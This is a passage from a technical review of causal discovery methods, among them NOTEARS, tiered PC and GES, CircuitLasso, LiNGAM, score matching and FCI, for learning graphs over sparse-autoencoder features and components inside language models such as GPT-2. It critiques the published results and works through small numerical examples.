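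The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this account. If half the features had no outgoing arrows, then in a quarter of random pairs only the first feature would have any. As long as those first features' effects were at least 0.01, these pairs alone would bring the score to 2.5. The reported score is 1.032 ± 0.034 for all three datasets. The paper does not explain why the scores are identical although the graphs differ.

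Removing the acyclicity penalty lowered the score from about 5.7 to 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. A simpler possible explanation is that, without the penalty, least squares adds arrows in both directions, so fewer random features lack outgoing arrows and fewer ratios reach the cap.

LogiQA, a set of logic questions, has the highest score, 5.77. The paper links this to the questions' cleaner deductive structure, but its histogram shows that the LogiQA prompts contain almost no words, because the dataset keeps the text in separate fields. If GPT-2 received those prompts, the graph cannot reflect deduction.

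The differences between methods are statistically significant across 15 runs, with five random seeds for each dataset. Since all the runs reuse the same prompts, this shows only that the result holds when the seed changes.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear although a transformer is not, that they use one layer of one language model, and that their baselines are lightweight adaptations of existing methods. The "ROME-style" baseline ranks features by variance, whereas the original ROME procedure corrupts the input and traces the effect through the network. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence, but even that overstates their support for a model graph, since they never intervened on GPT-2. The graphs may be useful as a summary of which features predict each other across 300 prompts, though the directions would still need a test on rescaled data.

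### NOTEARS on attention heads

A researcher can also run NOTEARS on larger parts of a network, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Mechanistic Validity's online documentation page *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* describes a script that fits a graph over these components and reports its structural Hamming distance from a known circuit. The example command uses 40 prompts on two language tasks. The page gives no measured distances, and according to the page, the matching script for PC does not exist yet.

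Forty prompts would be very few. GPT-2 Small, a common test model for such circuits, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. A table with one column for each of these and one row for each prompt would have almost four times as many columns as rows. Unpenalised regression could predict most columns perfectly from the others, so the choice of edges would depend largely on the L1 penalty. Each head also outputs a vector, which the researcher has to reduce to a single number, and the scale of that number will influence the arrows.

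A companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery*, says NOTEARS has the advantage of needing no prior knowledge of the architecture. But for an existing network, the researcher already knows the order that NOTEARS would estimate from data. The page also warns that an edge may be only a predictive relationship that passes through the activation vector shared by all the heads. It too reports no results, so using NOTEARS on attention heads is still a proposal, with no evidence yet of how well it works.

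## Using the network's known order and weights

NOTEARS estimates the order of the variables from data, but in a graph of features across a model's layers, the researcher already knows the order because arrows can run only from earlier layers to later ones. If the table has a column for each feature at each token position, and the model processes text from left to right, arrows also can't run from later tokens to earlier ones. The known order rules out loops, so the researcher only has to learn which earlier features are the parents of each feature.

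### Choosing parents one feature at a time

With a fixed order, a score-based method can choose each feature's parents separately. Among ten features in successive layers, the tenth has 512 possible parent sets, the ninth has 256, and so on down to one for the first. An exhaustive search therefore scores only 1,023 sets instead of about 4 × 10¹⁸ DAGs.

If the relations are linear and no common cause is missing, one regression per feature is enough to find its parents. Regressing a feature on all earlier ones gives non-zero coefficients only to its parents, because the other earlier features add no information about it once the parents are known. In the noisy three-feature example, regressing C on A and B recovers the true weights, 1 and 0.5.

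This regression works without causal faithfulness. In the cancelling example, C = −A + 0.5B + V, both PC and exact search returned the wrong collider because A and C are uncorrelated. Regressing C on A and B gives the correct coefficients, −1 and 0.5, because it estimates A's effect with B held fixed.

Knowing the order doesn't help with hidden causes. If column A is missing from the noisy example, B's coefficient comes out as 0.9 instead of 0.5. Even if B had no effect on C, its coefficient would be 0.4.

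### Tiers in PC and GES

PC and GES can use the same knowledge in the form of tiers. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) assigns each variable to a tier and forbids arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. Its tiers are periods of life in health studies, but a network's layers can also serve as tiers. If A, B and C are in successive tiers, the undirected chain A – B – C can only be oriented as A → B → C.

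Their tiered PC changes each phase of the algorithm:

1. When it tests an edge, it never conditions on variables from tiers later than both ends of the edge, since these cannot be causes of either.
2. It does not consider Z a collider in X – Z – Y if Z is in an earlier tier than X or Y.
3. It directs every remaining edge between tiers from the earlier one to the later one.
4. It then applies Meek's rules, including the fourth.

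A simpler method is to run ordinary PC and correct the arrows afterwards. With unlimited data, both methods give the right answer. On finite data, the simpler one can produce arrows that contradict the tiers, and Meek's rules may have spread the error to other edges before the arrows are corrected. In Bang and colleagues' simulations with 10 to 40 variables, building in the tiers from the start found more of the true edges with little or no increase in the share of false ones. Although the tiers contain no information about which edges exist, they help find true edges by letting the algorithm skip tests, each of which could delete one.

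Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025) adapt GES to use tiers in *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*. They set the BIC score to minus infinity for any graph that breaks the tiers. After each move, their algorithm directs the edges between tiers, then any other edges whose directions follow from those. They prove that, with unlimited data, the algorithm finds the smallest class of DAGs consistent with both the independences and the tiers.

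With each feature in its own tier, both algorithms turn the undirected triangle of the noisy example into the true graph. On the cancelling example, tiered PC still finds A and C independent in round zero and deletes their edge, so it returns A → B → C. Tiered GES recovers all three arrows because the tiers rule out the collider and, with 1,000 rows, the edge A → C improves the fit by far more than its penalty.

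Larsen and colleagues compared the algorithms on 10,000 simulated graphs with 7 to 20 variables in three tiers. Tiered GES usually came closest to the true graph. It found considerably more of the true edges than tiered PC, but also slightly more false ones.

Their test on real data used 22 variables in five tiers, recorded for 3,145 Danish men, and compared the output with a 30-edge graph drawn by two experts. When tuned to return 30 edges as well, tiered GES found 10 of the experts' edges and gave 8 of those the same direction. But very few of the shared edges lie within a tier, so the tiers supplied most of the directions. Likewise, in a feature graph that uses the layer order, only the presence or absence of edges can be evidence that the method works, because the layer order supplies the directions.

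Tiers are appropriate only if the order of the layers is the order of causes. In a data graph it isn't, and tiers would reverse the arrow from storm to delay whenever the network computes its delay feature before its storm feature. For a model graph, tiers alone are too permissive, because they allow arrows within a layer. Once the researcher forbids those too, the direction of every possible arrow is known, and a set of regressions can find which arrows exist.

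### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, CircuitLasso, is named after the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. In the notation used above for NOTEARS, it solves

minimise ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ with W block upper triangular

The columns of X are components such as neurons, sorted by their location in the network. "Block upper triangular" means that weights from location i to location j are fixed at zero unless i comes before j. These zeros replace the constraint h(W) = 0, which makes the problem convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The problem also splits into a separate Lasso for each location.

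Yin and colleagues place attention before the MLP within each layer. This matches GPT-2, but in models such as Pythia the two run in parallel, so arrows between them in the same layer should also be forbidden.

For SAE features, CircuitLasso takes one pair of layers at a time:

minimise ‖Zⱼ − ZᵢA‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Here Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the tables of feature activations in an earlier and a later layer, and A holds the weights between them. Another regression links the last layer's features to the answer the model should predict. Regressing between consecutive layers is enough in principle, since each layer's activation vectors determine everything computed after them. In practice, the regression leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which also carries information forward.

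The time for one pair of layers is proportional to MD²/√ε, where M is the number of prompts, D the number of features per layer and ε the accuracy required. That grows more slowly with D than the cubic time of NOTEARS, but D² is still large. With the 32,768 features per layer that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, each pair of layers has more than a billion weights. They had 8,551 sentences, so each regression had almost four times as many predictors as sentences. Without a penalty, a regression could probably fit every sentence perfectly, so the choice of λ is crucial.

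Yin and colleagues compare the compute CircuitLasso needs with that of EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. Both methods need one forward pass per prompt to collect activations, but EAP-IG needs another forward pass and a backward pass. Yin and colleagues prove that CircuitLasso takes less compute when prompts are long enough. For a 12-layer network with 24 locations and ε = 10⁻⁴, the minimum length by their formula is about 32 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only neurons. Replacing GPT-2 Small's 768 neurons with 32,768 features makes the term that grows with the square of this number about 1,800 times larger, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the SAE features they designed the method for.

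### A surrogate for the network

Yin and colleagues call their linear model a surrogate and do not claim that it identifies the true causal graph. Identifying it would require causal sufficiency, independent noise and linear relations, and they accept that a language model violates all three. Its activations are deterministic, so each regression's residual is linear approximation error rather than noise. They aim only for a "dependency skeleton", a record of which components influence which others, and use the weights to rank edges, not to measure effects.

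The CircuitLasso paper also argues that Reisach and colleagues' criticism of NOTEARS does not apply to its method, because the optimiser cannot choose the order of the variables. This is right about the direction of edges, but scale can still affect which edges survive. CircuitLasso puts the predictors on a common scale, but a target with a large variance will get more parents at the same λ unless the targets are rescaled too.

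Their defence against hidden causes is weaker. They say that the L1 penalty removes weak dependencies whatever their source, so the skeleton is conservative and keeps only the strong ones. But a hidden common cause can produce a strong dependency. In the example above, B has no effect on C but gets a coefficient of 0.4 when A is missing, and any penalty strong enough to remove that edge would also remove many real ones.

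### How accurate is it?

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain known circuits. They used 16 synthetic tasks and one realistic language task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must identify which of two people received something. They compared CircuitLasso with EAP-IG and its simpler predecessor, EAP. The table gives averages per task. The false and missed edges cover only the synthetic tasks, and the last row shows what a graph with no edges would score.

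| Method | SHD, all 17 tasks | SHD, 16 synthetic tasks | False edges | Missed edges | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | – | – | about 60 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 33.7 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | – |

Yin and colleagues describe the result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy", and the figures support this description. CircuitLasso matched EAP-IG exactly on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks and took a third of the time. The nonlinear variant, which replaces the weighted sums with kernels or small neural networks, was slightly more accurate but slower than EAP-IG.

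Parity is a modest result, though, because most of the true circuits have only two or three edges and CircuitLasso beats the empty graph by less than one edge on average. On five of the 16 tasks, it does no better than the empty graph. It finds only about 40 percent of the true edges in an average task, and missed edges make up 81 percent of its errors. The averages imply that on IOI, the one realistic task, CircuitLasso and EAP-IG each had a distance of about 16, compared with about 12 for EAP.

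The nodes in this test are model components, not SAE features. The data are also more informative than ordinary text. CircuitLasso was run on both the normal prompts and the altered versions that EAP uses for comparison, and the changed words make components vary in ways that matter for the task.

### What CircuitLasso found in GPT-2

SAE features have no known true graph, so Yin and colleagues present a case study. They ran GPT-2 Small on sentences from CoLA, which are labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and averaged each feature over the tokens of each sentence. They then traced the strongest edges backwards from features that predict the label.

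Some of the paths are plausible, such as a chain of similar features for words ending in "-self" that runs from layer 8 to layer 12, as one would expect when layers pass information on unchanged. Another edge leads from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this edge spurious and suggest that biases in the training data caused it, since the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. But the sentences used for the regression are enough to explain the edge, so it is not evidence of a bias inside GPT-2. CoLA contains examples such as "He said that himself was hungry", and averaging over tokens makes both features high for such a sentence. Switching off the hunger feature and watching the "-self" feature would show whether the network uses the connection.

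They also describe an edge from "eating" in layer 8 to "hunger/thirst" in layer 9 as apparently anti-causal, because people get hungry before they eat. This is not a problem in a model graph, because a network can use a mention of eating to infer hunger.

To check the circuits, they removed features from GPT-2 and measured how well the remaining ones reproduced its behaviour. The results were similar to those of SHIFT, the intervention-based method of Marks and colleagues. This supports the choice of features but not the edges between them. They removed individual edges only in the fitted linear model, so that test cannot show whether GPT-2 has those edges.

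The debiasing test doesn't involve edges between features either. The task is to predict a person's profession from a biography after training on data where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. CircuitLasso fits a sparse classifier to the SAE features of a single layer, and a person picks out the important features that relate to gender and sets them to zero. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8 percent for an ordinary classifier to 81.5 percent, and retraining the classifier without those features raised it to 96.9 percent. SHIFT reached 77.1 and 96.0 percent and took more than eight times as long. The method is clearly useful for this purpose, but Yin and colleagues present the test as a demonstration of usefulness, not as a test of multi-layer circuits.

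### When earlier features determine each other

Determinism remains a problem even when the order is known. In the noiseless example, B is exactly 2A, and C = A + 0.5B + V. A regression of C on A and B estimates weights a and b, but aA + bB equals (a + 2b)A, so every pair with a + 2b = 2 fits equally well, no matter how many rows of data there are.

As with NOTEARS, the L1 penalty picks a = 0 and b = 1 and loses the real edge A → C. Standardising the predictors doesn't solve this. It makes the two columns identical, and the penalty no longer prefers either, so the answer depends on the software:

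| Method, with a very small penalty | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lasso on the original scale | 0 | 1 |
| Lasso on standardised columns, adjusting one weight at a time, A first | 2 | 0 |
| Lasso on standardised columns, adjusting both weights together from zero | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row is right only by luck. CircuitLasso's optimiser adjusts all weights together, so if it starts from zero it gives identical columns equal weights, and in this example the true weights happen to be equal after standardising. If the truth were C = 1.5A + 0.25B + V, the data would be the same, so CircuitLasso would give the same answer, which would then be wrong.

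In the noisy version, B has some variation of its own, and 1,000 rows give a = 1 and b = 0.5 with standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.03. If B's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard errors grow to about 0.63 and 0.32, but the estimate of the combined effect a + 2b is still accurate to about 0.03. So regression can reliably show that a group of near-duplicates influences C, but not which member does. Features that persist from layer to layer, like the "-self" chain in GPT-2, form such groups.

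### Edges read from the weights

The researcher also has the weights of the network and the SAEs. These weights describe the mechanism whether or not the features vary separately in the data, so determinism does not prevent the researcher from reading them.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, link features by comparing decoder directions, without running the model on any text. They take a feature of a layer's output and find the feature with the most similar direction in the previous layer's output, in the MLP's output and in the attention output. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pattern of matches suggests where the feature came from:

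| Match in previous layer | Match in MLP or attention | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Already present, then processed |
| Low | High | Newly created in this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by similarity |

The matches were tested on Gemma 2 2B by removing an active predecessor from the activation vector and checking whether the target feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched the target off much more often than removing a random choice from the five closest, so similarity gives some information about causation. Removing one predecessor had less effect when others were also active.

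Similar directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. Two features can point the same way but never be active on the same text, and one feature can affect another without pointing in a similar direction. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found effects without similarity in Pythia-160M. They looked for combinations of a layer 7 feature and a layer 8 MLP feature that together predict a target feature in layer 8's output. On tokens where both predicting features were active, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target moved by at least two of its standard deviations.

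Of the 262,735 combinations tested, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0 percent of these, the target's similarity to both earlier features was below 0.7, so a search for close matches would have missed them. Strong effects were still more common at high similarity, occurring in 70.2 percent of combinations where the MLP feature and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5 percent overall. In Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations, 53.6 percent of strong effects were below the threshold. They call the results preliminary.

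This is evidence only against comparing decoders, and the weights can still be useful. A later feature responds to an earlier one's decoder direction v through its own encoder, whose weights w may point elsewhere. Adding one unit of the earlier feature changes the later feature's encoder score by the product w · v, provided that nothing between them reacts. Droste and colleagues meet this condition by re-encoding the altered vector immediately, so the product gives the exact change in the score, and only the TopK selection afterwards can complicate the result. Laptev and colleagues describe how Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used this product in a related way to trace circuits with transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

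Across a whole layer, the product covers only the direct route. Attention depends on the input and an MLP responds nonlinearly, so no fixed number can describe the routes through them. We also can't tell from the weights how often a route is used.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses weights to describe individual features rather than connections between them. Liu and Deng multiply the encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens activate a feature, and the decoder direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Multiplying the decoder direction by the next layer's attention matrices shows how the feature could affect where each head looks. In Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features promote a clear group of related tokens. Liu and Deng paired these features with comparable ones that lack a clear group. In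 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing the feature with a clear group had the larger effect on the score of its top token. These results can supply a graph's last edges, from features to output tokens, but not the edges between features.

### Co-activation graphs as a baseline

The simplest data-driven graph connects features that are active together and points each edge from the earlier layer to the later one. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds one for each prompt in Gemma 2 2B. It keeps features that are among the five strongest on at least one token, and connects two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. It then drops features that are active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text and splits the rest into connected groups.

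With so few tokens, the correlation mostly measures whether two features are active on the same tokens. Two features that are both active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whether or not either influences the other. If one of them is equally active on a second token of a 30-token prompt, the correlation falls to about 0.7 and the edge disappears. The graph also cannot show attention moving information between tokens, because it compares features only at the same token. Plain correlation also cannot distinguish direct influence from a common cause.

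The groups can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues switched off the group for the country in a question and amplified the group for another country, the model gave the other country's answer in 96 percent of cases, even though the questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups. The same procedure worked in 75 percent of cases for swapping the word to be translated, but in only 48 percent for swapping the verb to be transformed. Because these interventions act on whole groups, which Deng and colleagues chose partly for their effect on the output, they provide no evidence for any particular edge.

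A co-activation graph requires one forward pass per prompt and a table of correlations, so it is a good baseline for CircuitLasso or any more elaborate method. The added complexity of these methods is useful only if their graphs predict the effects of interventions better than the correlations do.

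## When direction is unknown or causes are hidden

Regression along the layers requires an order for the features and a reasonably complete table of them, and a researcher may have neither. Features within a layer have no order, averaging over tokens discards token order, and in a data graph the order of the layers doesn't show which features cause which. Any table small enough for causal discovery also omits thousands of features, some of which influence several of the features it includes.

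The methods below try to recover the direction from the data or allow for hidden causes. Any direction they find among features of one layer can only belong to a data graph.

### LiNGAM

The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM) assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own noise, and that the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the data determine the whole DAG, including the edge directions that PC and GES leave undetermined.

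To see why, let A and U be independent coin flips, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let B = 2A + U as in the noisy example. (LiNGAM formally requires continuous noise, but coins make the arithmetic easier to follow.) Regressing B on A gives a slope of 2, and regressing A on B gives a slope of 0.4.

| A | U | B | Residual of B on A | Residual of A on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
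| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.2 |

In the true direction, the residual is U, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever A is. In the wrong direction, the residual is uncorrelated with B, as in any least-squares regression, but it still depends on B. It is always −0.2 when B is 3 and 0.6 when B is 1.

The wrong residual equals 0.2A − 0.4U, so it combines the same two variables as B. By the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem, two sums of independent variables cannot be independent if they share a non-Gaussian variable. The theorem does not apply to shared Gaussian variables, because jointly Gaussian variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. LiNGAM therefore cannot direct the edges of the original noisy example, where all the noise is Gaussian.

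Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, turn this asymmetry into an algorithm:

1. For each variable, regress all the others on it and measure how strongly the residuals depend on it.
2. Put the variable with the least dependence first in the order, since a variable without parents is independent of all these residuals.
3. Replace the other variables with their residuals and repeat until every variable has a place.
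4. Regress each variable on the ones before it to estimate the weights.

With non-Gaussian noise in the three-feature example, the algorithm places A first. Regressing B and C on A leaves the residuals U for B and 0.5U + V for C. Regressing C's residual on B's leaves V, so B comes next. The proof does not assume causal faithfulness, so the algorithm also recovers all three arrows in the cancelling example.

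On simulated data that followed the model exactly, DirectLiNGAM was much more accurate than the original LiNGAM algorithm, which can get stuck in local optima and whose ordering steps depend on the scale of the variables. It was also much slower. With 100 variables, 2,000 rows and a sparse graph, DirectLiNGAM took about 20 hours of processor time, while the original took about a minute. When Shimizu and colleagues supplied about half of the ancestor relations, DirectLiNGAM's time fell to 7.5 hours. *Estimation of Structural Causal Model via Sparsely Mixing Independent Component Analysis* (Harada and Fujisawa, 2020) replaces the separate ordering and weight-fitting stages with a single penalised fit for sparse graphs, and reports better results than LiNGAM and NOTEARS.

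### What counts as noise in a network

SAE features are strongly non-Gaussian, which suits LiNGAM, but they are less likely to meet its requirement that a feature's residual be independent of the feature's parents. A forward pass adds no noise, so the residual consists of omitted features, SAE error and any nonlinear effects the linear fit misses, and each of these can depend on the parents.

Omitted features often influence both a parent and its child. The SAE error comes from the same activation vector as the features, so there is little reason to expect the two to be independent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that relies on their dependence. The method looks for directions in the error that recur when particular features are active together, and turns them into new features.

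The nonlinearity can make the residual depend on the cause even if the noise before it is independent. Suppose B = max(0, 2A + U) with the same coins. When A is 1, B is 3 or 1, and when A is −1, B is always 0. The residual of B on A is therefore ±1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is −1, so it depends on A even though A → B is the true direction. The reverse regression also leaves a dependent residual. DirectLiNGAM still returns an order because it only selects the least dependent residuals, but that order is not guaranteed to be right.

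LiNGAM is worth trying on a few dozen features in a data graph, using the encoder's scores before ReLU or TopK and one row per prompt. The researcher should test each residual for independence from the parents on held-out prompts, and treat a direction as unsupported if the test fails. LiNGAM's assumptions are plainly false for activations after TopK and for deterministic relations. As Yang and colleagues point out, the usual linear models give every variable its own noise source. If B is exactly 2A, regressing either variable on the other leaves a residual of zero, which is independent of everything, so the test cannot determine the direction.

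### Additive noise models

An additive noise model replaces the straight line with a curve, Y = f(X) + N, where N is independent of X. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that such a model fits in only one direction, apart from a few special combinations of function and distribution. The best-known exception is a linear function with Gaussian noise. If f is nonlinear, the direction can usually be identified even when the noise is Gaussian.

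For example, let B = A² + U, where A and U are independent standard Gaussian variables. Subtracting A² from B leaves U, which is independent of A. In the reverse direction, A is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever B is, so the best prediction of A from B is always zero and the residual is A itself. Its spread grows with B, because a large B usually comes from an A far from zero. The residual is independent of the predictor only when A predicts B, so the method returns A → B.

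To apply this to a pair of features, a researcher fits a flexible regression in each direction and tests whether each residual is independent of that regression's input. If both pass, the data do not determine the direction. If both fail, the model is wrong for this pair, perhaps because of a hidden cause, and the researcher has reason not to trust a direction from any method that assumes additive noise.

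Fitting a flexible curve accounts for a nonlinear average response, but not for noise whose size varies. In the ReLU example with coins, the residual around the best curve is still ±1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is −1. Additive noise models therefore also need the scores from before ReLU. They are most useful for a few pairs whose direction matters, where the researcher can look at the two residual plots. They don't help if one feature is an exact function of the other, because the true direction then has no noise.

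### Score matching

Testing residuals for every possible order is slow. Score matching instead finds the order using the gradient of the log probability density, which is called the "score" and is unrelated to BIC. SCORE, a 2022 method by Paul Rolland and colleagues, assumes nonlinear relations with additive Gaussian noise and identifies a leaf, a variable without children.

For B = A² + U, the log-density is −½A² − ½(B − A²)² plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to B is −1 everywhere. With respect to A, it is −1 + 2B − 6A², which changes from row to row. In general, the second derivative with respect to a leaf is constant, because the leaf appears only in its own noise term. A variable with children also appears inside their nonlinear functions, so the second derivative with respect to it varies.

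SCORE estimates these derivatives from the table, puts the variable whose derivative varies least at the end of the order, removes it and repeats. It then prunes the edges by regression. The method needs the nonlinearity because in the linear noisy example, the second derivatives for A, B and C are −6, −1.25 and −1 in every row, so all three variables look like leaves.

Later versions of score matching do not require Gaussian noise, but they still need a smooth density and independent additive noise. Activations after ReLU or TopK have a spike at zero, so their density is not smooth there. A deterministic relation confines the data to a surface, so the data have no ordinary joint density. The encoder's values before ReLU or TopK avoid the spike, so score matching is a reasonable experiment on a few dozen features if their relations are visibly curved. If the estimated causal order changes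 between random halves of the prompts, that is a reason to discard it.

### How much one missing feature matters

All three methods assume that no common cause is missing. When column A is missing from the noisy example, the regression of C on B picks up part of A's effect as well as B's own, which explains the coefficient of 0.9:

0.5 + 1 × 2/5 = 0.9

The second term is A's effect on C multiplied by the slope of A on B. With 1,000 rows, the estimate is 80 percent too high and its standard error is only about 0.015. More data would shrink the standard error but not the bias. Omitting A can also hide an edge. If A's effect on C were −1.25, the two terms would cancel and B would appear to have no effect.

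When many features are missing, their contributions add up. Suppose a hundred omitted features each have an effect of 0.05 on C and a slope of 0.05 on B. Together they shift the coefficient by 0.25 if all the signs agree, but typically by only about 0.025 if the signs are random. A researcher who chose features for one behaviour has probably left out many with related meanings, so the signs may well agree.

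With non-Gaussian noise, independence tests can show that something is wrong here, but not whether B influences C. The residual of C on B is now 0.2A − 0.4U + V, which shares A and U with B = 2A + U. It therefore fails the independence test in the true direction, and the reverse regression fails too.

Hoyer and colleagues extended LiNGAM to hidden variables in 2008. Their estimation method tends to stop at local optima and requires the number of hidden variables to be specified in advance, according to *Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants* (2026). Successors such as ParceLiNGAM, RCD and BANG test residuals instead, but none can fully identify a bow, in which one variable directly causes another and the two also share a hidden cause. Bows are probably common among features, because earlier computations that feed one feature often also feed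 its descendants.

Even perfect knowledge of the independent sources would leave some ambiguity about the size of a direct effect. Suppose A is unobserved, B = 2A + U, and C = 2A + 0.5U + V. Since V appears only in C, B may cause C but C cannot cause B, provided that all of a cause's sources carry through to its effects. If A is the hidden common cause, the direct effect of B on C is the ratio of U's coefficients, 0.5/1 = 0.5. If U is the hidden common cause, the effect is the ratio of A's coefficients, 2/2 = 1. Both explanations fit the data equally well.

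### FCI and its edge marks

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) does not assume causal sufficiency but, as Averin and colleagues note, still needs the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct tests. It first removes edges much as PC does. When there are hidden causes, the variables that separate a pair may include some that are not neighbours of either one, so FCI builds a larger candidate set, called Possible-D-SEP, and tests again. It then identifies colliders and uses an extended version of Meek's rules to add further edge marks.

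The output is a partial ancestral graph (PAG), whose edge ends can carry an arrowhead, a tail or a circle:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may cause Y, they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| X o–o Y | The data leave both ends open |

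An arrow in a PAG is a weaker claim than an arrow in a DAG. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022) point out in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* that FCI cannot distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. X and Y can also share a hidden common cause even when the PAG contains the arrow X → Y.

FCI needs other variables related to a pair to find a bidirected edge between them. Suppose storms cause both flight delays and power cuts, strikes also cause delays, and overloaded grids also cause power cuts. The table has accurate columns for everything except storms. Delays and power cuts are dependent, but strikes are independent of power cuts, so delays cannot cause power cuts. If they did, strikes would also cause power cuts by causing delays. By the same reasoning, power cuts cannot cause delays, because overloaded grids are independent of delays. FCI correctly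 returns delays ↔ power cuts, whereas PC finds two colliders that require opposite directions for the same edge.

Without such helpers, FCI avoids unsupported conclusions but establishes very little. In the noisy example with A missing, it returns B o–o C. The researcher can supply the layer order by forbidding an edge mark, which gives B o→ C. The result is the same whether B's direct effect on C is 0.5 or zero.

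In a model graph, a bidirected edge between two features means that an omitted feature or part of the SAE error feeds both. Such an edge can hint at where to look for a missing feature when the two are in different layers, but it is expected within one layer, where features always share inputs. In a data graph, the hidden cause might be a topic, a language or a genre. If the features are poor detectors, the actual events they represent, such as storms and delays, are also hidden causes of the feature columns, and FCI may return bidirected or open edges between features where arrows connect the events.

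The number of extra tests depends on how many candidates each pair has. A pair with 10 candidates has 1,024 possible conditioning sets, and a pair with 30 has about a billion. A variant called RFCI avoids most of the extra tests but returns a somewhat less informative graph. Score-based hybrids such as GFCI run fewer tests because they start from the graph that fast GES returns. In the storm example, no DAG fits all the independences, so GES adds a false edge, such as one from strikes to power cuts. GFCI then removes that edge using independence tests and marks the ends of the remaining edges using FCI's rules.

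FCI or GFCI is worth running on a few dozen clearly distinct features to see which edges remain when hidden causes are allowed. Neither is suitable for a table that contains near-duplicate features or a layer that another layer predicts almost exactly, because both methods still assume faithfulness. *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) uses FCI in a more natural setting, where a language model extracts factors from the data and assigns their values, and FCI learns a data graph over them.

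Newer models are pretrained to predict a causal graph from a data table. *FoundCause* (2026) represents hidden causes with eight learned vectors and uses a confounding score for each pair when it predicts edges. *CDFM* (2026) marks hidden causes with bidirected edges, but if a pair also has a directed edge, it records only the directed one. With A missing, its correct output for B and C would therefore be B → C, which would not warn a user that the regression coefficient is biased. Anyone who tries such a model on features should first test it on simulated tables with the same sparsity and kind of omitted causes.

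### Reading a graph from attention

*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) was an early paper to apply causal discovery inside a transformer. Its method, ABCD, uses the tokens of a single input rather than features as nodes, and needs only one forward pass per input.

In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. If M is the matrix of attention weights and the value vectors are uncorrelated with equal variance, the covariance between the tokens' outputs is MMᵀ. ABCD computes this matrix for the last attention layer, derives partial correlations from it, and runs an algorithm related to FCI on them to produce a PAG for that input. The proof that the true graph belongs to the equivalence class that the PAG represents assumes that a causal graph generated the sequence, that each output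 vector identifies its token, and that the discovery algorithm is sound.

They used the graphs to find small sets of words that explain BERT's classification of a film review. For reviews of 60 tokens, the sets had 3.5 words on average, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights directly. For film recommendations, the explanations were smaller than those of one baseline in about a quarter of sessions and larger in about a tenth. These results support using the method to find short explanations, but the experiments did not test individual edges.

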